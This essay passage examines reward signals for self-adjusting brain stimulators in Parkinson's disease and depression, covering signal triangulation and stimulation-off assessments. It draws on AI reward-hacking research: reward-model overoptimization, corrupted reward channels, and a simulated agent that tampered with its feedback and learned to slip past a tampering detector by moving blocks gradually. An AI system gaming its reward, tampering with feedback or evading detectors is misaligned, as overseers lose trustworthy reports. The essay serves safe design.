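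These groups are tiny, but the comparison with continuous stimulation was blinded, unlike the one in ADAPT-PD. The patients also improved even though the current helps to produce the signal used to control it, so a control signal can be useful without being independent of the stimulator. Oehrn and colleagues had checked that gamma activity followed symptoms across the whole range of currents each device could use, and a designer needs to know this about any control signal.

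The device's behaviour at night shows that the relation between a brain signal and symptoms can change outside the conditions in which it was useful. Gamma activity falls during sleep, and the controller responded by raising the current. It spent 96% of the night at the high setting and used about 36% more energy than continuous stimulation. Nobody reported harm, but the extra current was a response to sleep, not symptoms. Beta power also falls during sleep, but a beta-driven controller would probably have lowered the current.

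This gamma signal would be a worse reward than beta. A learning controller rewarded for reducing gamma activity, in order to prevent dyskinesia, could lower the current, as Oehrn's fixed rule does. But because the peak can also disappear at high currents, the controller might instead learn to raise the current, which could cause the dyskinesia it was supposed to prevent. It could also change the stimulation frequency. Pulses at 130 Hz put the peak at 65 Hz, and pulses at 155 Hz would put it at 77.5 Hz, so a device that measured only a narrow band around 65 Hz would register the shift as a large improvement.

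Rewarding more gamma activity would be no safer, because stimulation can produce gamma oscillations even in patients off medication. *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation induces finely-tuned gamma oscillations in the absence of levodopa* (Wiest, Tinkhauser and colleagues, 2021) reports this in about a third of 14 such patients. The evidence linking gamma activity to faster movement also comes from short sessions. Mathiopoulou and colleagues note that dyskinesia sometimes appears only after minutes or hours of strong stimulation, too late for their protocol to capture.

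### Beta as a reward, symptom by symptom

Beta power is a defensible reward for treating slowness in patients who have a clear beta peak that still follows their movement while stimulation is on. The experiments make it likely that beta oscillations contribute to slowness, but not that they account for most of it. The reward should therefore stop increasing once beta power falls to the level at which the patient moves well. The threshold in Gao's study allowed this, whereas the simulated controllers' rewards kept increasing with further suppression. Someone also has to measure movement separately, because the part of the slowness that does not depend on beta would otherwise go unnoticed.

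The case is weaker for stiffness. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe stiffness as less closely linked to beta power than slowness is, and neither Werner nor Swan measured it when they raised beta activity. Until someone does, patients whose beta power falls still need to be examined for stiffness.

Beta power should not be used as the reward for avoiding dyskinesia. Medication already lowers beta power, and patients on medication often need less stimulation current to avoid involuntary movements. A low reading can therefore mean either that the patient is moving freely or that the patient has dyskinesia. A controller rewarded for lowering beta power can keep raising the current after the patient is moving freely, so the current needs a separate limit.

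Freezing of gait seems to depend on how long bursts of beta activity last. Fleeting and colleagues describe work in which bursts were longer in people who freeze, and longer still during freezing itself. Stimulation that responded to long bursts improved walking and freezing about as much as continuous stimulation did. In the same work, stimulation at 60 Hz helped walking and freezing but did not improve slowness or tremor compared with no stimulation, so a controller that can choose its own frequency needs to be judged on more than one outcome. Burst length may be worth testing as a reward signal for reducing freezing, with walking as the held-out outcome, but average beta power has not been shown to suit that role.

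Koeglsperger and colleagues find that beta power has a limited and inconsistent relation to problems with mood, thinking and sleep, so there is no good case for using it as a reward when treating these symptoms.

Tremor is the clearest reason not to base a controller's reward on beta power alone. According to the same review, beta does not track tremor. Feldmann's team set aside two patients who had mainly tremor, and stimulation still suppressed beta in them in the usual way. Feldmann and colleagues also cite a neurofeedback study in which patients who trained to lower their beta activity started movements sooner but had more tremor. If that holds up, a controller could earn its reward with no artifact and a real gain in movement while the patient's tremor got worse. Patients with tremor are not rare. All 14 people in Werner's study had either the tremor form of the disease or a mixed form,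 so even someone whose slowness follows beta closely may need a separate measure of tremor.

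## Checking several signals against one another

Beta power can fall while a patient's tremor gets worse, and every other signal also misses some changes in the patient's condition. Recording several signals is an obvious precaution. The treatment is probably working if beta power falls, the patient taps faster, and a motion sensor registers less tremor. The extra signals add less if a single fault could make all of them appear to improve at once.

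### Triangulation

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they study causes of disease that they cannot easily test in a trial. One method they use is triangulation, which *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines as combining results from approaches whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and researchers must allow for differences in when and how long people were exposed to the suspected cause. Researchers should also name the main biases of each approach and, where possible, the direction in which each bias would push the result.

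Running several statistical methods on one dataset does not provide independent checks, because the same measurement errors and missing variables affect every method. Even different kinds of study can share a bias. For example, researchers might use both a statin trial and a study of people whose genes mimic the effect of statins to test whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. If statins also affect the heart by some route other than LDL cholesterol, the genes probably do too, and both studies would be wrong in the same way.

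The most useful comparisons are between approaches with opposite biases. Lawlor and colleagues discuss three kinds of evidence that lower blood pressure prevents heart disease. The likely biases should have exaggerated the effect in trials and in studies that followed people over time, yet genetic studies found the largest effect. Duration therefore explains the difference better than bias does, since the genes act for life and the trials lasted less than five years on average.

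Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, recommend identifying the most important weakness in the existing evidence and then looking for evidence that does not share it. They are writing about the causes of disease, but their reasoning also applies to judging whether a patient has improved, and *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* explicitly allows the approaches to differ in how they measure the variables.

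### Five additions to one electrode

Suppose a controller earns reward for lowering beta power at one electrode, and its designers are considering five other measures.

| Added measure | Errors it can share with the electrode | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Second brain electrode | Stimulation artifact, movement, heartbeat, suppression of a correlate | Damaged lead |
| Scalp EEG | Stimulation artifact, movement, perhaps suppression of a correlate | Activity of the face muscles |
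| Wearable motion sensor | None from the electrical recording | Counts dyskinesia as activity |
| Timed finger-tapping | None from the electrical recording | Practice, effort |
| Diary | None from the electrical recording | Mood, expectation, memory |

The second electrode adds the least, because the same current reaches both. Scalp electrodes are farther away and use a separate amplifier, so they could help reveal a fault in the implanted one, but the pulses reach the scalp too. The other three measures avoid these electrical faults but can share errors. For example, a patient in a good mood may be more active, try harder at the tapping test and fill in the diary more generously.

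Inactivity affects the electrode's reading and the motion sensor's activity count in opposite ways. A current that keeps the patient in a chair can make the electrode's reading look better by removing walking artifacts, but it would lower the activity count. If beta power falls and activity rises, inactivity cannot be the explanation, but dyskinesia can, because it can accompany low beta power and the sensor counts it as activity. A diary with a question about troublesome dyskinesia would detect this.

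Even when all the measures are accurate, a change in them may not be due to the stimulation. If the patient takes levodopa an hour before the controller tries a new setting, every measure may improve, and the controller will attribute the improvement to the setting. Trying the settings many times in random order would help separate the effect of the stimulation from that of the drug, but adding a sixth measure would not.

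Disagreement between signals can also mislead. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, points out that random error can look like a difference in bias, so comparisons need precise results. The apparent conflict between beta power and hand speed in Cui's patient, for example, could be chance, or it could arise because the hand test took 30 seconds each afternoon while beta power was averaged over the day. Wolters adds that researchers may selectively report the results that agree, which is a reason to have someone other than the device's developers make some of the comparisons.

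### Two signals from the same simulated cells

Carter and colleagues rewarded one of the simulated controllers described earlier for suppressing a synaptic signal in the globus pallidus internus. Beta power in the same region fell by 63% compared with the untreated Parkinsonian state. They present this as a success, noting that the reward had not included beta power.

Agreement between the synaptic signal and the beta measure is weak confirmation, because both come from the same ten simulated neurons. The synaptic signal depends on when the neurons fire, and the beta measure comes from their voltage. The two signals' frequency bands also overlap from 13 to 20 Hz. A current that disrupted the neurons' firing could lower both signals whether or not it helped the patient. Fixed stimulation, which involves no learning, also lowered beta power by 60%.

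The controller also used beta power as one of six inputs for choosing the stimulation. The same model simulates the thalamus, so the researchers could have run a better test by counting failed relays there and keeping that count out of both the reward and the inputs. The count would still not have measured a symptom, but it would have measured activity in different cells.

### The arithmetic of agreement

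Suppose each of three signals is misleading at 10% of settings, meaning that it improves although the patient does not. If the errors are independent, all three are misleading at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of settings, and a fourth such signal would reduce this to 0.01%. If a common cause such as stimulation artifact accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points, all three are misleading at about 8% of settings, and a fourth such signal would leave this almost unchanged.

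Even a 0.1% chance that a setting misleads all three signals is less reassuring when a controller searches many settings. Ten frequencies, ten amplitudes and ten pulse widths give 1,000 combinations. If each combination independently has that 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one misleads all three signals is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take five independent signals. For a controller with only 31 settings, like Gupta's, the chance is about 3% if the three signals are independent but 92% if they share the common cause.

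Neighbouring settings often behave alike, which lowers these figures. If the 1,000 settings formed 100 groups of ten that succeeded or failed together, the 63% would fall to about 10%. Also, the controller will settle on a misleading setting only if that setting's false improvement is larger than the true improvement from any other setting.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same problem for scores on a continuous scale. They study groups of AI judges that score a language model's answers, but the mathematics applies to any set of measurements. If *J* measures have equally variable errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent measures would. The common cause in the example gives a correlation of about 0.78, so the three signals are equivalent to about 1.2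 independent ones. Adding more signals with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1.3.

They also calculate how much the remaining error can inflate the score of the setting a search chooses. If a controller picks the setting with the highest average score out of *K*, the expected overstatement is at most √(2*v* ln *K*), apart from any error that is the same at every setting. Here *v* measures the spread of the averaged error. If each signal's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the limit for 1,000 settings is 3.7 points with one signal, 2.1 with three independent signals, and 3.4 with three that share the common cause. The formula assumes that very large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve, or rarer. An amplifier that fails badly at one setting could produce a much larger overstatement.

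Watching for disagreement between the signals does not reveal an error that they all share. If all three show an improvement of 6 points, the patient may have improved by 6, or may not have improved at all while a shared error added 6 to every signal. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores cannot distinguish such cases without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

The outside measure has errors too. If a patient taps slowly after a bad night, all three brain signals will appear to overstate the improvement, as if they shared an error. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures, so that researchers can calculate each signal's error against both and keep only the part that appears both times. This works if the outside measures have unrelated errors. A tapping test and a diary might meet this condition on most days, but a bad night could affect both.

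### Several reward models at once

AI researchers have tested whether combining several imperfect measures protects a system that searches for reward. A reward model is a program trained on people's choices to score a language model's answers. A language model trained against a reward model for too long tends to produce answers that score well but that people would not prefer, which is called overoptimization. Researchers combine the scores of several reward models in an ensemble, hoping that the models make different mistakes.

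*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gave an optimistic assessment of this method but used artificially generated preference labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of their three tasks and looked more closely at where the diversity came from. They trained five language models from scratch with different random starting points, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different initial training each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

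Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, and that ensembles whose members differed in their initial training outperformed those whose members differed only in the later stage. Some failures remained because every member made the same mistake. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answers. They measured success mainly with other models instead of people, so they may have missed errors that those models shared.

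Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members all share one large network and differ only in their final layer, and others whose members also differ in small trainable additions to the network. A comparison it cites found the second design better at preventing overoptimization, as we would expect if sharing less of the network leads to fewer shared errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still concluded that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it, unless they have more information about unfamiliar answers. The 2026 proof about shared errors helps explain this limit.

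For a stimulator, three formulas applied to the same local field potential are like reward models with the same initial training. Noise may affect their results differently, but an artifact in the recording will affect them all. Measures from different instruments offer more protection, though the table above shows that they can also share errors.

### When the true reward can be learned

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked when a system can work out its true reward from observations that may be corrupt. It cannot if any kind of corruption is possible, because every world in which a high reading is good has a counterpart in which a high reading is bad and corruption hides the difference. The system makes the same observations in both worlds, so a choice that does well in one does badly in the other.

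The problem becomes solvable if designers can limit the corruption. Suppose observations from at most *q* situations are corrupt, and the rest are exactly right. The system can then learn a situation's true reward by observing that reward from a situation known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* situations. If at most one observation may be wrong, three are enough, because at least two will be correct and match. With only two, the system couldn't tell which was right if they disagreed.

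Ordinary reinforcement learning does not meet this condition, because the system learns the reward of a situation only while it is in that situation. A stimulator's recordings have the same weakness. If stimulating at 155 Hz corrupts the recording, every recording of the patient at 155 Hz is corrupt, and recordings at other frequencies don't show how the patient did at 155 Hz.

The theorem is about situations, but we can apply the same majority rule to instruments. A system might use two brain electrodes, a scalp EEG, a motion sensor and a diary. If the stimulation current makes all three electrical recordings look better while the patient gets worse, a majority vote would accept the false result, three to two. Guarding against three corrupt sources would take at least seven sources in total. Designers would also have to know in advance how many sources could be corrupt, and clinical measures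 are too noisy for the correct ones to agree exactly.

A safe source is more practical than a vote. A clinician who does not know the settings could provide one by scoring a video of the patient tapping and walking. In the theorem, one such source is enough. But in practice the score is noisy and covers only what the camera records, so it would not show whether the patient is depressed or sleeps badly.

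Everitt and colleagues also propose quantilization, a method for systems without a safe source. The controller chooses at random from all settings with a reward above a threshold, instead of choosing the one with the highest reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of settings are corrupt, but this limit rises to 0.49 if 8% are corrupt, as with the common cause above. These figures assume that good settings are plentiful and that the controller has tried every setting once, which is hard to justify in a patient because some settings are harmful.

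### Asking about a setting that is not running

Another approach, described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), has the system choose two actions independently. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore doesn't automatically receive the corrupted score.

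For example, setting A deserves a score of 6 and setting B deserves 2, but B adds 10 points to any score given while it is running. An ordinary learner gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 12, so it chooses B. Now suppose the controller runs each setting half the time and asks about each equally often:

| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| While A is running | 6 | 2 |
| While B is running | 16 | 12 |
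| Average | 11 | 7 |

A wins by 4 points, the true difference. The method assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. If B added 10 points only to answers about B, the averages would be 6 for A and 7 for B, and the controller would choose the wrong setting. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real situations.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collected apples and could alter its feedback by pushing the blocks that stored it. An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. With the better of the two decoupled versions, the agent tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. An agent trained on feedback it could not alter also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, and earned 14.8.

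A brain recording breaks the assumption completely, because it only measures the effect of the setting that is running. A setting that flattens the recording improves only its own score. The method also requires a supervisor who can accurately judge an action that nobody has taken. A clinician can reject a dangerously high current in advance, but cannot say how well a patient will walk at a new combination of frequency and amplitude until the patient has received that stimulation.

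Part of the idea could still help with patients' ratings. A patient could try setting A on Monday and B on Tuesday, then rate both days on Wednesday with a third setting running. If Wednesday's current makes the patient more cheerful, it may raise both ratings by a similar amount, so they could still be compared. This would not work if a setting left a lasting desire for more of it, as in the man who asked his doctor for a higher voltage, because the memory of that feeling could raise the rating for that setting alone. The effects of Monday's current would also have to fade before Tuesday's test.

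### Adding a signal to the reward or keeping it as an alarm

Designers who have an extra signal can include it in the reward or use it only to warn that something may be wrong. Including it can help when the signals have different errors. Suppose an effective setting improves three signals by 3 points each, while an artifact at another setting improves one signal by 12 and leaves the others unchanged. A reward based on the average improvement is higher for the artifact, by 4 points to 3, but one based on the least improved signal is higher for the effective setting, by 3 points to 0. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score in an ensemble generally worked less well than the other ways they tried of combining scores, and no formula can remove an error that affects all three signals equally.

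A signal that is included in the reward is no longer a held-out measure. A signal used only as an alarm remains more useful as a check, because the controller is not rewarded for silencing it.

Uesato and colleagues tested what happens when a tampering detector becomes part of the reward. They first trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent not used in its training. They then penalized a new agent whenever the detector indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode if the detector's score passed a cutoff. The agent learned to tamper by moving the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the cutoff. The researchers suggest instead using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, which does not train the system to evade the detector.

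The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the signal behind it. If an alarm automatically turns down the current and the controller then receives less reward, the controller can learn to avoid triggering it. It would be safer to pause learning, return to a setting that a clinician has already checked, and have someone examine the patient before learning resumes. The controller should not learn from the pause as a penalty. Designers would also have to avoid discarding controllers until one no longer triggers the alarm, since that selects for controllers that evade it.

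A second electrode shares too many errors with the first to be a good alarm, so it is probably more useful in the reward, where averaging two recordings reduces random noise. The motion sensor, timed task and diary are better kept out of the reward and used as alarms. Using several alarms will produce more false warnings than using one. If each of the three gave a false warning on 2% of days, independently, a patient would get a false warning about every 17 days. Requiring two alarms to agree would make false warnings rare, but it would miss harms that only one of them can detect.

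Alarms based on clinical measures can also be slow. If hand speed varied from day to day as much as it did in Cui's patient, clinicians would need almost three months of daily tests on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one in his scores. A motion sensor worn all day collects more data and might warn of tremor or inactivity sooner, but it would not detect slurred speech or a change in mood.

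## Assessments with stimulation switched off

Motion sensors, timed tasks and diaries are usually used while the patient's stimulator is running. Switching it off lets researchers compare the same patient with and without stimulation. This also keeps stimulation artifact out of the recording and lets clinicians see whether symptoms return, whether the signal still rises and falls with them, and whether the patient is worse than before treatment. An off period can last from a few seconds to several weeks, depending on which of these questions the researchers want to answer.

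### Pauses of a few seconds

The artifact stops when the current does, but the brain takes longer to return to its untreated state. In the earlier toy example, the recording during stimulation was *m* = *x*₀ − *ku* + *bu*, where *ku* is the true fall in the oscillation and *bu* is the current's direct effect on the recording. Just after switch-off, *bu* is gone but the oscillation is still low, so *m* = *x*₀ − *ku*. Once the treatment has worn off, *m* = *x*₀. The sudden change in the recording, −*bu*, therefore measures the artifact, and the gradual change that follows, *ku*, measures the effect on the brain.

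Suppose beta power reads 10 before treatment and 4 during stimulation. If the reading jumps to 8 when the current stops and then climbs slowly to 10, stimulation had lowered the oscillation by only 2, and stimulation artifact accounted for the other 4. A controller would have been rewarded for the full measured drop of 6.

Measuring the brain's response with stimulation off works only if the response lasts until the recorder has recovered from the pulses. In Werner's experiment, the rise in cortical beta power outlasted each burst of current by only about 400 milliseconds. A recorder that needed a second to settle would have missed it, and researchers might have mistaken a real response for artifact. Short pauses take very little treatment time from the patient. A controller with 31 settings, like Gupta's, could pause for five seconds at each setting and lose less than three minutes of stimulation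 in total.

In *Deep Brain Stimulation Induces Antidepressant Effects by Restoring High‐Fidelity Communication*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2026) made their "DBS-on" recordings in patients with depression immediately after stopping the current, when the pulses could no longer contaminate the signal but the brain had had little time to change. Comparing these with recordings from the seconds before switch-off would also show how large the stimulation artifact had been.

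### How long symptoms take to return

Pausing stimulation for a few seconds tests the recording but gives little information about the patient, because most symptoms return more slowly. Temperli, Ghika and colleagues (2003), in *How do parkinsonian signs return after discontinuation of subthalamic DBS?*, examined 35 people with Parkinson's disease nine times in the four hours after switching off their stimulators. Tremor returned first and axial signs, which affect posture, balance and walking, returned last. After two hours, the patients had reached 90% of their total worsening. Temperli and colleagues concluded that clinicians need to wait at least three hours to judge the effect of stimulation.

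An assessment made soon after stimulation is switched off can underestimate the benefit of stimulation, because some of that benefit remains. *Association of deep brain stimulation washout effects with Parkinson disease duration* measured finger tapping every two minutes for 50 minutes after switch-off. Patients quickly lost part of the benefit, then slowly lost more.

An assessment soon after switch-off can also overestimate the benefit of stimulation. *Unravelling delayed therapy escape after thalamic deep brain stimulation for essential tremor?* describes 12 patients whose stimulators had become less effective over the years. Their tremor rebounded as soon as the current stopped. Three days later the rebound had passed, but the tremor was still stronger than during stimulation. If a patient's tremor score were 3 with stimulation, 9 just after switch-off and 6 three days later, the lasting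 benefit would be 3 points, but an immediate test would measure 6.

In dystonia, muscles contract involuntarily and twist part of the body, often the neck. In *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia*, Honkanen, Korpela and colleagues (2021) studied 12 patients who had taken almost six months on average to reach their best response to stimulation. With stimulation on, their symptoms were 67% milder than before surgery. This improvement fell to 27% within about half an hour of switching stimulation off, and to 4% after two days. The same researcher did all the examinations and knew whether the stimulator was on, so expectation may have affected the scores.

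A plateau does not prove that washout is complete. According to Honkanen's summary of Levin, Singh and colleagues' (2013) *Onset latency of segmental dystonia after deep brain stimulation cessation*, a double-blind crossover study, neck dystonia returned within ten minutes and did not worsen over the next five hours. Honkanen's patients also seemed stable for the first two hours, but were clearly worse two days later. In Grips, Blahak and colleagues' (2006) *Patterns of reoccurrence of segmental dystonia after discontinuation of deep brain stimulation*, eight patients whose dystonia affected neighbouring parts of the body lost their benefit sooner. Their jerking movements returned quickly and their sustained postures more slowly.

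| Symptom | Return after switch-off |
|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease: tremor | Within minutes |
| Parkinson's disease: slowness and stiffness | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Parkinson's disease: axial signs | 3 to 4 hours |
| Cervical dystonia | Partly within minutes, fully within 2 days |
| Segmental dystonia | Back to the level before surgery within 4 hours |
| Generalized dystonia | From immediate return to lasting benefit |
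| Depression, in patients who had responded | Slight return after 5 days |

These times also affect how researchers compare a signal with a symptom. In Feldmann's experiment, when beta power had returned to its starting level, patients were still tapping faster than they had at the start, perhaps only because slowness took longer to return.

### Recordings without treatment over 44 months

Repeated recordings with stimulation off can show whether the unstimulated signal changes over years. In *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power*, Behnke, Peach and colleagues (2025) recorded 33 people with Parkinson's disease at up to four visits, from the days after surgery to 44 months later. At each visit, patients had been off medication for at least 12 hours and off stimulation for at least 30 minutes.

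Beta power at the peak rose during the first three months. Behnke and colleagues attribute the low early values to the surgery, which temporarily disturbs the tissue around the electrode. A researcher who used a recording from the first week as the baseline could therefore mistake recovery from surgery for worsening disease.

Between the first recording and a visit three or twelve months later, the peak's frequency also changed by more than 5 Hz in half of the 48 hemispheres compared. The Percept tracks a band 5 Hz wide, so a peak at the centre of that band leaves it after moving more than 2.5 Hz. The device then measures lower beta power even if the oscillation is as strong as before. A controller would be rewarded for the lower reading without having caused it, and a full spectrum recorded with stimulation off would reveal the error.

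Behnke and colleagues list each patient's motor score at these visits (higher is worse) beside the score without medication before surgery. At the latest visit, 12 of the 33 patients were worse than before surgery. Parkinson's disease normally progresses and the scores vary widely, so this is not evidence that stimulation harmed them. One patient scored 15, 59 and 36 at three visits within a year. The group's average was slightly better at the latest visit than before surgery, 45 compared with 51, but that may not be a lasting benefit. By Temperli's timings, some symptoms would not yet have returned if clinicians examined the patients only 30 minutes after switching stimulation off.

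To find out whether stimulation itself worsens the untreated condition, researchers need a comparison group of similar patients who never received it and who also stop their medication for the test. A small trial described in *Deep Brain Stimulation in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease* came close to this design. Every six months for two years, patients stopped medication for a week, and those with stimulators switched them off too.

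### Sham periods in depression trials

In depression, patients' expectations can change the outcome, so the off period should be blinded. The Shanghai trial used a blinded crossover of two weeks of active stimulation and two weeks of sham, with a two-day washout before each. Lv and colleagues report that the 18 patients who completed the crossover had an average score on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a clinician's interview on which higher scores are worse, of 11.1 with active stimulation and 20.5 with sham. A preprint, *Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis-Nucleus Accumbens Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression*, gives a similar difference of 9.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 13.5).

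This effect is large enough that the average patient would have qualified for the trial again after two weeks of sham, since entry required a score of at least 17. During the unblinded phase, scores had fallen by an average of 10.1 points across all 26 patients. Two weeks without stimulation seem to have removed most of that improvement in the patients who completed the crossover.

*Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* reports that the patients could correctly identify their stimulation settings despite the blinding, so expectation may have exaggerated the benefit of stimulation. A correct guess does not prove this, because a patient who becomes depressed again has a good reason to guess sham. Asking for a guess on the first day, before mood has had much time to change, would help to separate the effect of expectation from guesses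 based on mood.

Carry-over from earlier stimulation would make the benefit look smaller. All patients had received months of stimulation before the first sham phase, and its effects may have lasted into that phase. In some patients who had active stimulation first, a brain signal that stimulation had lowered stayed low during sham. The paper recommends longer washouts, although these would also leave patients untreated for longer.

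The Dutch trial that Bergfeld and colleagues reported in 2016 also put the blinded comparison after tuning. PsyPost's *Deep brain stimulation reshapes emotional networks in treatment resistant depression* describes up to a year of adjustments, with an evaluation every two weeks, before patients entered the double-blind phase. This order avoids testing settings before clinicians have finished adjusting them. Testing too early may be one reason earlier sham-controlled trials found so little effect. However, a crossover after tuning only shows whether patients who reach that stage still need stimulation, so it can't establish how many people offered the surgery would benefit.

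Stimulators sometimes stop by accident, for example when a battery runs out. Runia and colleagues cite such cases, along with blinded trials, as evidence that the long-term benefit in depression is not just a placebo effect. Accidents have an advantage over planned tests, because a patient who relapses before anyone notices the fault cannot be reacting to the news that stimulation has stopped. But doctors are more likely to hear about an interruption that caused a relapse than one that made no difference, so a collection of these cases will overstate the risk of relapse.

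In a randomized withdrawal trial, researchers randomly assign patients who are doing well to continue stimulation or switch to sham, then compare how many relapse. Each patient goes through only one change and can return to treatment at the first clear sign of relapse instead of completing a fixed period. The trial has to be larger, because patients no longer serve as their own comparison. If 60% relapsed on sham and 20% on active stimulation, researchers would need about 23 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

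### What each result supports

The table applies when the off period is long enough for the symptom being assessed and the examiner does not know whether stimulation is on.

| Signal after switch-off | Symptoms after switch-off | Most likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps back at once | Unchanged | Artifact, with no current benefit from stimulation |
| Jumps back at once | Return | Stimulation helps, but the recording was corrupted |
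| Returns gradually | Return over a similar time | Working treatment, with a signal that tracks it |
| Returns gradually | Unchanged | Stimulation was suppressing a correlate, or the benefit outlasts the change in the signal |
| Stays improved | Return | The signal no longer tracks the symptoms |
| Stays improved | Stay improved | Lasting benefit, natural recovery or a washout that was too short |
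| Any | Worse than before treatment | Rebound, progression of the disease or harm from stimulation |

The signal alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, so someone also has to examine the patient's stiffness. If an oscillation climbs back over the hour after stimulation is switched off, stimulation may have been relieving stiffness by suppressing the oscillation. But the oscillation may only be correlated with stiffness, and the patient may have been stiff all along. The change in the signal can reverse completely whether the treatment worked only while it was on or the signal was tampered with.

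Even a signal that returns together with the symptoms need not be a mediator. The Shanghai recordings show how easily a signal can appear to fit. Lv and colleagues compared 18 patients before treatment, after six months of stimulation and after five days with the stimulator off. In the 13 who had responded, depression scores rose slightly during those five days but stayed well below their starting level. Three features of the brain recordings behaved differently:

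- Theta power (3–12 Hz) at the stimulated site and gamma power in the nucleus accumbens stayed raised.
- The coupling between these two rhythms, which had strengthened during treatment, fell back to its starting level.
- The slope of the power spectrum, or how steeply power declines from low to high frequencies, went part of the way back.

The slope matched the depression scores best, but Lv and colleagues think it reflects the local effect of the current whether or not the patient benefits. It was also steeper during stimulation than after the washout in the five patients who had not responded. A designer who based the reward on the signal that most closely followed the return of symptoms might have picked the least useful of the three signals.

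The depression scores may have lagged behind the patient's condition. The earlier Shanghai paper describes the Hamilton scale as covering the past two weeks. If so, a score taken after five days without stimulation also covers nine days with it, and part of the apparent lasting benefit may just be the patient's account of those nine days. The scores at the end of each two-week blinded phase avoid this problem.

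The two Shanghai papers, which describe the same registered trial, also report opposite results for theta power. In the 2025 paper, active stimulation lowered theta compared with sham in nine patients, and higher theta went with worse depression. In the 2026 paper, theta rose with treatment in patients who responded, and higher theta went with greater improvement. The 2025 paper measured theta relative to total power, whereas the 2026 paper separated rhythms from the sloping background of the power spectrum. The 2025 team also acknowledged difficulty controlling for artifacts. Because this one trial could be used to support rewarding a controller for either lowering or raising theta, theta is not ready to be a reward.

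### The risks of stopping

Most of Honkanen's patients tolerated two days without stimulation, but one patient's severity score rose from 0 to 28, almost twice the score before surgery, and the researchers restarted the stimulator within ten minutes at the patient's request. Four of the 12 had brief side effects when stimulation resumed, including nausea, dizziness and trouble speaking. A supervised off period therefore needs someone present who can restart the device, and patients should not go home until clinicians have seen how fast their symptoms return.

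In the early-stage Parkinson's trial, patients completed every week-long washout during the first two years. Most felt their tremor, stiffness and slowness gradually worsen over the week, and one found it emotionally difficult. Others noticed no significant effect or even some relief. Patients coped partly by exercising and spending time together. People with advanced disease may be unable to do either, and someone who becomes too stiff to move or swallow safely needs treatment at once.

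Switching stimulation off in patients treated for depression may bring the illness back, and these patients have a raised risk of suicide. The Shanghai trial let patients or the research team end any phase early and move to the next. This protects patients, but it can bias the result if researchers ignore those who end a phase early. Suppose ten patients enter a sham phase, and the four who relapse worst end it in the first week with scores of 28. If the other six score 16, averaging only those who finished gives 16, while including everyone's last score gives 20.8.

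The time spent without stimulation also differs greatly between diseases. Four three-hour assessments a year would leave a person with Parkinson's disease without stimulation for 12 hours, while four two-week sham periods would leave a person with depression untreated for eight weeks. Routine off periods are reasonable for slowness or tremor. For depression, it makes more sense to test the treatment with a single sham period, then use relatives' reports and records of daily life for monitoring.

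### Hiding the off period from the controller

A learning controller should not be able to predict an off period or earn reward from it. Suppose stimulation always stops at noon on the first Monday of the month, and the controller's reward still counts beta power while the current is off. Extra current before noon might reduce the reward by 1 point for energy use but add 1 point for each of the next three hours by keeping beta power lower, a net gain of 2. The controller could learn to overstimulate before the off period. Beta power would then return more slowly, and researchers could mistake the delay for a longer-lasting treatment effect.

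Leaving the off period out of the reward removes this incentive, because extra current beforehand no longer increases the reward afterwards. The date should still be unpredictable, because a controller that uses the time of day as an input may behave differently before the test even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. A computer outside the stimulator could choose the date at random within an agreed window, much as the UCSF bipolar trial hides the start of its comparison.

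Patients need more notice of the test than the controller does, because they have to consent to the period without stimulation, avoid driving during it and know how to get stimulation restarted. In Parkinson's disease, the test should also take place at a fixed time after the last dose of medication, or the drug's effect could hide the return of symptoms. The date of the test can still vary.

Learning should stay paused during the recovery period, as in the off period. All of Honkanen's patients who stayed off stimulation for two days regained their usual benefit within three days of restarting, but only four of the 12 reported doing so within half an hour. If learning resumed immediately, the controller would attribute this recovery to whatever settings it was trying. It would be safer to restart at a setting a clinician has already checked and to discard the recordings until the patient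 has returned to normal.

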